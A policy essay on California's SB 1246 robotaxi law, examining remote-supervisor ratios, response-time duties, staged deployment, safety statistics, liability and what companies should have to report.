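The bill had no ratio when it reached a second Assembly committee on 1 July, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September, and it takes effect in July 2028. The final text, as posted on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 1246*, 2026), requires enough staff to "immediately respond" whenever a vehicle or an incident needs remote support.

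The ratio was partly about jobs. The trade union SEIU California, which sponsored the bill, argued that the new jobs should be in the United States because robotaxis replace human drivers there. A company with 3,000 vehicles would need 1,000 remote supervisors on duty at one per three vehicles and 600 at one per five. Jobs may be a good reason for a ratio, but that reason should be judged separately from safety.

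### What is wrong with a ratio

The evidence for one to five comes from a different job, continuously monitoring several automated vehicles without driving or assisting them. The Assembly Committee on Transportation cites a study of this job by Bogg and Birrell. Participants' awareness and decisions were best with five vehicles, and they could handle nine for short periods. With three, they tended to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for a problem and calling for unnecessary handovers.

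If those results apply to robotaxis, the original ratio of one to three might have made supervision worse. But Waymo's helpers answer requests rather than watch a set of cars, so the study doesn't show whether one helper for 43 cars is enough. The committee nevertheless used the same research to argue that higher ratios are still safe.

A single ratio can also be too lax for a new company with a small fleet and too strict for an established company with a large one. The highway cars described earlier each need a minute of help in every 18. With one supervisor for every five cars, a fleet of 18 would have four supervisors and miss 1.5% of calls that can't wait. It would need six to miss fewer than 0.1%. A fleet of 1,800 would need 360 supervisors under the same rule, although 128 would meet the 0.1% target.

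Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike, despite their very different tasks. The objection is sound, because a remote driver is fully occupied by one moving car, while an assistant may need only seconds to answer a question.

A ratio does have the advantage that an inspector can check it by counting people and cars, whereas checking whether a company responds "immediately" requires the company's records.

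### Response times and duties

| Rule | Supervisors per vehicle | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis proposal, September 2026 | One driver in each car | Not applicable |
| California DMV rules, April 2026 | No ratio | 30 seconds for first responders |
| SB 1246, March version | At least 1 to 3 | Immediate remote response; technician on scene in 10 minutes |
| SB 1246, May version | At least 1 to 5 | DMV to set a maximum for technicians |
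| SB 1246, as signed | No ratio | Immediate remote response; 30 seconds for first responders; DMV guidelines for technicians |
| Bill promised by Senator Markey, March 2026 | No ratio mentioned | Standards for network delay |

The Minneapolis proposal would go back to continuous supervision. *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars* (Timar-Wilcox, 2026) reports that driverless cars would need a driver, paid the minimum wage. This would remove the saving from on-call supervision, and Mackworth's results suggest that the driver's attention would soon decline.

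The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight but doesn't limit how many systems each person may oversee. Such a rule can cover very different technologies, but it leaves companies and courts to decide how much oversight is adequate.

California's new duty to respond immediately is demanding if read literally, because no finite team can guarantee that somebody is always free when calls arrive at random. In the example above, even 21 supervisors would miss about one call every two hours. A regulator will have to decide how many seconds a company has to answer a call and what share of calls it must answer in that time.

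The period over which a company measures the share of requests it answers matters as much as the share itself. A company that answers 99.9% of requests over a year could still answer none for almost nine hours, and those hours might fall during a blackout. A target for each hour would reveal the failure.

The law excuses a company if wider telecommunications failures cut off its vehicles. A power cut that leaves the network working would not count, so the company would still have to respond to a surge of calls like the one in San Francisco. The law also requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions, but the company identifies that number in its own planning. The number will be much smaller if the company assumes that calls arise independently than if it plans for a blackout.

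A 10-minute response time for technicians is impractical on some California highways, where, as opponents of the rule pointed out, exits can be more than 60 miles apart. The final law instead requires the DMV to publish guidelines on reasonable response times. Companies must also warn local officials when a fleetwide failure may create a traffic hazard or impede an emergency response. An earlier version required a warning whenever an event might affect several vehicles, and the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance worried that minor alerts would overload emergency staff.

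There are no federal standards for remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). When Markey published his findings in March, he promised a bill on helpers' location and qualifications, network delay and reporting. A limit on network delay would be useful for remote driving, but in remote assistance the wait for a free helper can be far longer than the network delay. In the earlier surge example, the wait reached 26 minutes, while a typical network delay is a quarter of a second.

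State rules on autonomous vehicles may not last. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in February, would override all such state and local laws, the Senate Judiciary Committee noted.

### Does supervision excuse an unfinished product?

Critics fear that companies will use remote supervisors to justify releasing cars that aren't ready. *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, quotes the state senator who wrote SB 1246 as saying that Californians shouldn't be "test subjects for unfinished technology". The danger is real because supervisors can prevent accidents only when something alerts them in time. A company that cites its supervisors as a reason to release its cars still has to show that the cars are safe whenever nobody is watching.

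One response is to release cars in stages. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules under which a company tests first with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to offer a commercial service. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars operate.

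These distances can reveal common faults but not rare ones. With one merge every 15 miles, 50,000 miles includes about 3,300 merges. If all of them went well, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,100 fail. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 merges without a failure, or 4.5 million miles of driving.

The California DMV therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that companies must describe how their evidence supports the argument, but don't have to submit all of that evidence. This saves regulators from reading huge files, but makes it harder for them to find weaknesses the company overlooked.

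A regulator could strengthen staged release by letting a company add cars only after it shows that its supervisors answered requests quickly during its busiest hours and in a simulated surge. The DMV may be able to do this through its power to limit fleets, without setting a fixed ratio of supervisors to cars.

The other reply is that a supervised fleet should be compared with human drivers, not with perfection. If the fleet is already safer than the drivers it would replace, keeping it off the road until it never crashes would lead to more deaths. Hickert and colleagues use a similar standard, but they compare with a capable and attentive driver. This is stricter than comparing with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

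Deaths are too rare to settle the comparison quickly. At 4 million miles a week, human drivers would have about two fatal crashes a year. A fleet that was 20% safer would have about 1.7, and detecting that difference would take many years. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, which would take roughly 75 weeks, to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is below human drivers' rate.

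Injuries and less serious crashes provide evidence sooner, but only when expressed as rates. The Assembly Committee on Transportation reports 218 injury crashes, only seven of them serious, and two deaths involving autonomous vehicles across the United States since 2021. Without the number of miles driven, these figures don't show whether the vehicles are safer than human drivers. A fair comparison would also use similar roads, weather and times of day.

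### Who takes the blame

A robotaxi helper can become a "moral crumple zone", like the supervisors of software agents whom Passi and Singh describe. The term comes from Elish's analogy with a car, whose front crumples to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

The helper who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin could easily end up in this position. That person made a mistake, but Waymo had chosen the question, the view of the scene and the rule that let the car act on one answer. A helper who answered 84 requests an hour, the earlier estimate for 30-second requests, and was right 98% of the time would make about 13 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. Mistakes at that rate are predictable, so the company has to design for them.

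California's rules mostly put the penalty on the company. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police send the notice to the manufacturer, and SB 1246 lets city and county lawyers sue manufacturers that violate its requirements. This gives companies a reason to improve the system, but they could still dismiss a helper to make a problem look solved.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a supervisor drives remotely. SB 1246 requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. These requirements are sensible, but they make it easier to treat a remote driver as an ordinary one. If the company gave the driver five seconds to respond and a delayed video image, it should bear more of the responsibility. Investigators can determine this only if they know what the driver saw, how long they had and what they could do.

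None of this means companies should remove the supervisors. In a letter to the federal road safety regulator, Markey (2026) writes that remote helpers are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

A robotaxi company keeps the money it saves on supervisors, while other road users bear much of the risk. Conklin (2026), who represents California's cities, argued in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that existing law didn't require companies to provide help at the scene, which could leave local emergency staff to deal with stalled cars.

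This affects how many supervisors a company will choose to employ. In the example with 400 cars, the best team had 17 people when the calculation counted all the harm. If the company pays for only a quarter of the harm, a team of 14 is correctly the cheapest from its own point of view. Compared with the team of 17, the smaller team saves the company 14 cents per car per hour but costs everyone else 49 cents, and missed calls become more than four times as common.

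Fines can correct this if they are large enough. According to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the largest fine is $10,000 for each vehicle still blocking emergency services more than half an hour after officials request a technician. The maximum for other violations is $5,000.

The effect of fines depends on how courts count violations. At least three robotaxis obstructed emergency services during the San Francisco blackout. Even if all three had qualified for the largest fine, the total would have been $30,000, far less than the roughly $3.5 million a year it would cost to keep ten extra helpers on duty around the clock at $40 an hour. But if each of the 1,593 long stops counted as a separate $5,000 violation, the fines would come to about $8 million. A company would then have a strong reason to prepare for a surge by hiring people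 or designing cars that need less help.

Robotaxis may also benefit passengers and other road users, particularly if they cause fewer crashes than human drivers. But a benefit to the public doesn't compensate the person whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. Fair terms would include compensation for those who are harmed, as well as evidence that the average person is safer.

### What companies should publish

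A company can cut staff without anyone outside noticing. Suppose the company with 400 cars cuts its team from 21 to 17. Missed calls rise from about one every two hours to eight an hour. If one missed call in 100,000 leads to a crash, the first crash would come after about 18 months on average. The company's own records would show the change within a day, because it would miss about 186 calls instead of 13.

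The best argument for making companies publish coverage and response times is that a regulator could use them to see that a team of supervisors is too small before anybody is hurt. Crash statistics show the harm only after it has happened, and they are too sparse to reveal the shortage quickly.

California's new law does only part of this. The official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) lists quarterly reports on technicians' response times, stalled vehicles, crashes and fleetwide failures, and the DMV must publish summary statistics. The summary doesn't mention how often cars request remote help or how long they wait for it. The March version of the bill would have required companies to report each month how many incidents involved manual control, but the final summary doesn't include that requirement.

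A separate federal bill that Markey introduced in January would require companies to report miles travelled, unplanned stops and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The public could use the mileage to calculate rates of crashes and stops, but still couldn't tell how many of the stops happened because no helper was free.

Companies have reasonable objections to publishing raw counts of interventions. A cautious car may ask many questions that it could answer itself, so a high count doesn't prove that the car is unsafe. The DMV stopped requiring reports of every disengagement, where a test driver or the car switches off automated driving, because it found they gave little useful information about safety. It now requires a report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction has affected the system's driving.

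Publishing only the number of requests could make things worse, because a company could improve its figure by making cars request help less often, including when they should. Companies should therefore also report how many requests went unanswered, how long the slowest 1% took in the busiest hour, how often the answer changed what the car did, and how many cars stood in traffic while they waited. Independent reviews of randomly chosen trips would help detect cars that failed to request help.

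Companies also say that detailed figures are trade secrets. A rival might learn something about a company's software from the types of requests its cars send, but would learn much less from the share answered within ten seconds. A regulator could publish that share for each city and keep the detailed records confidential.
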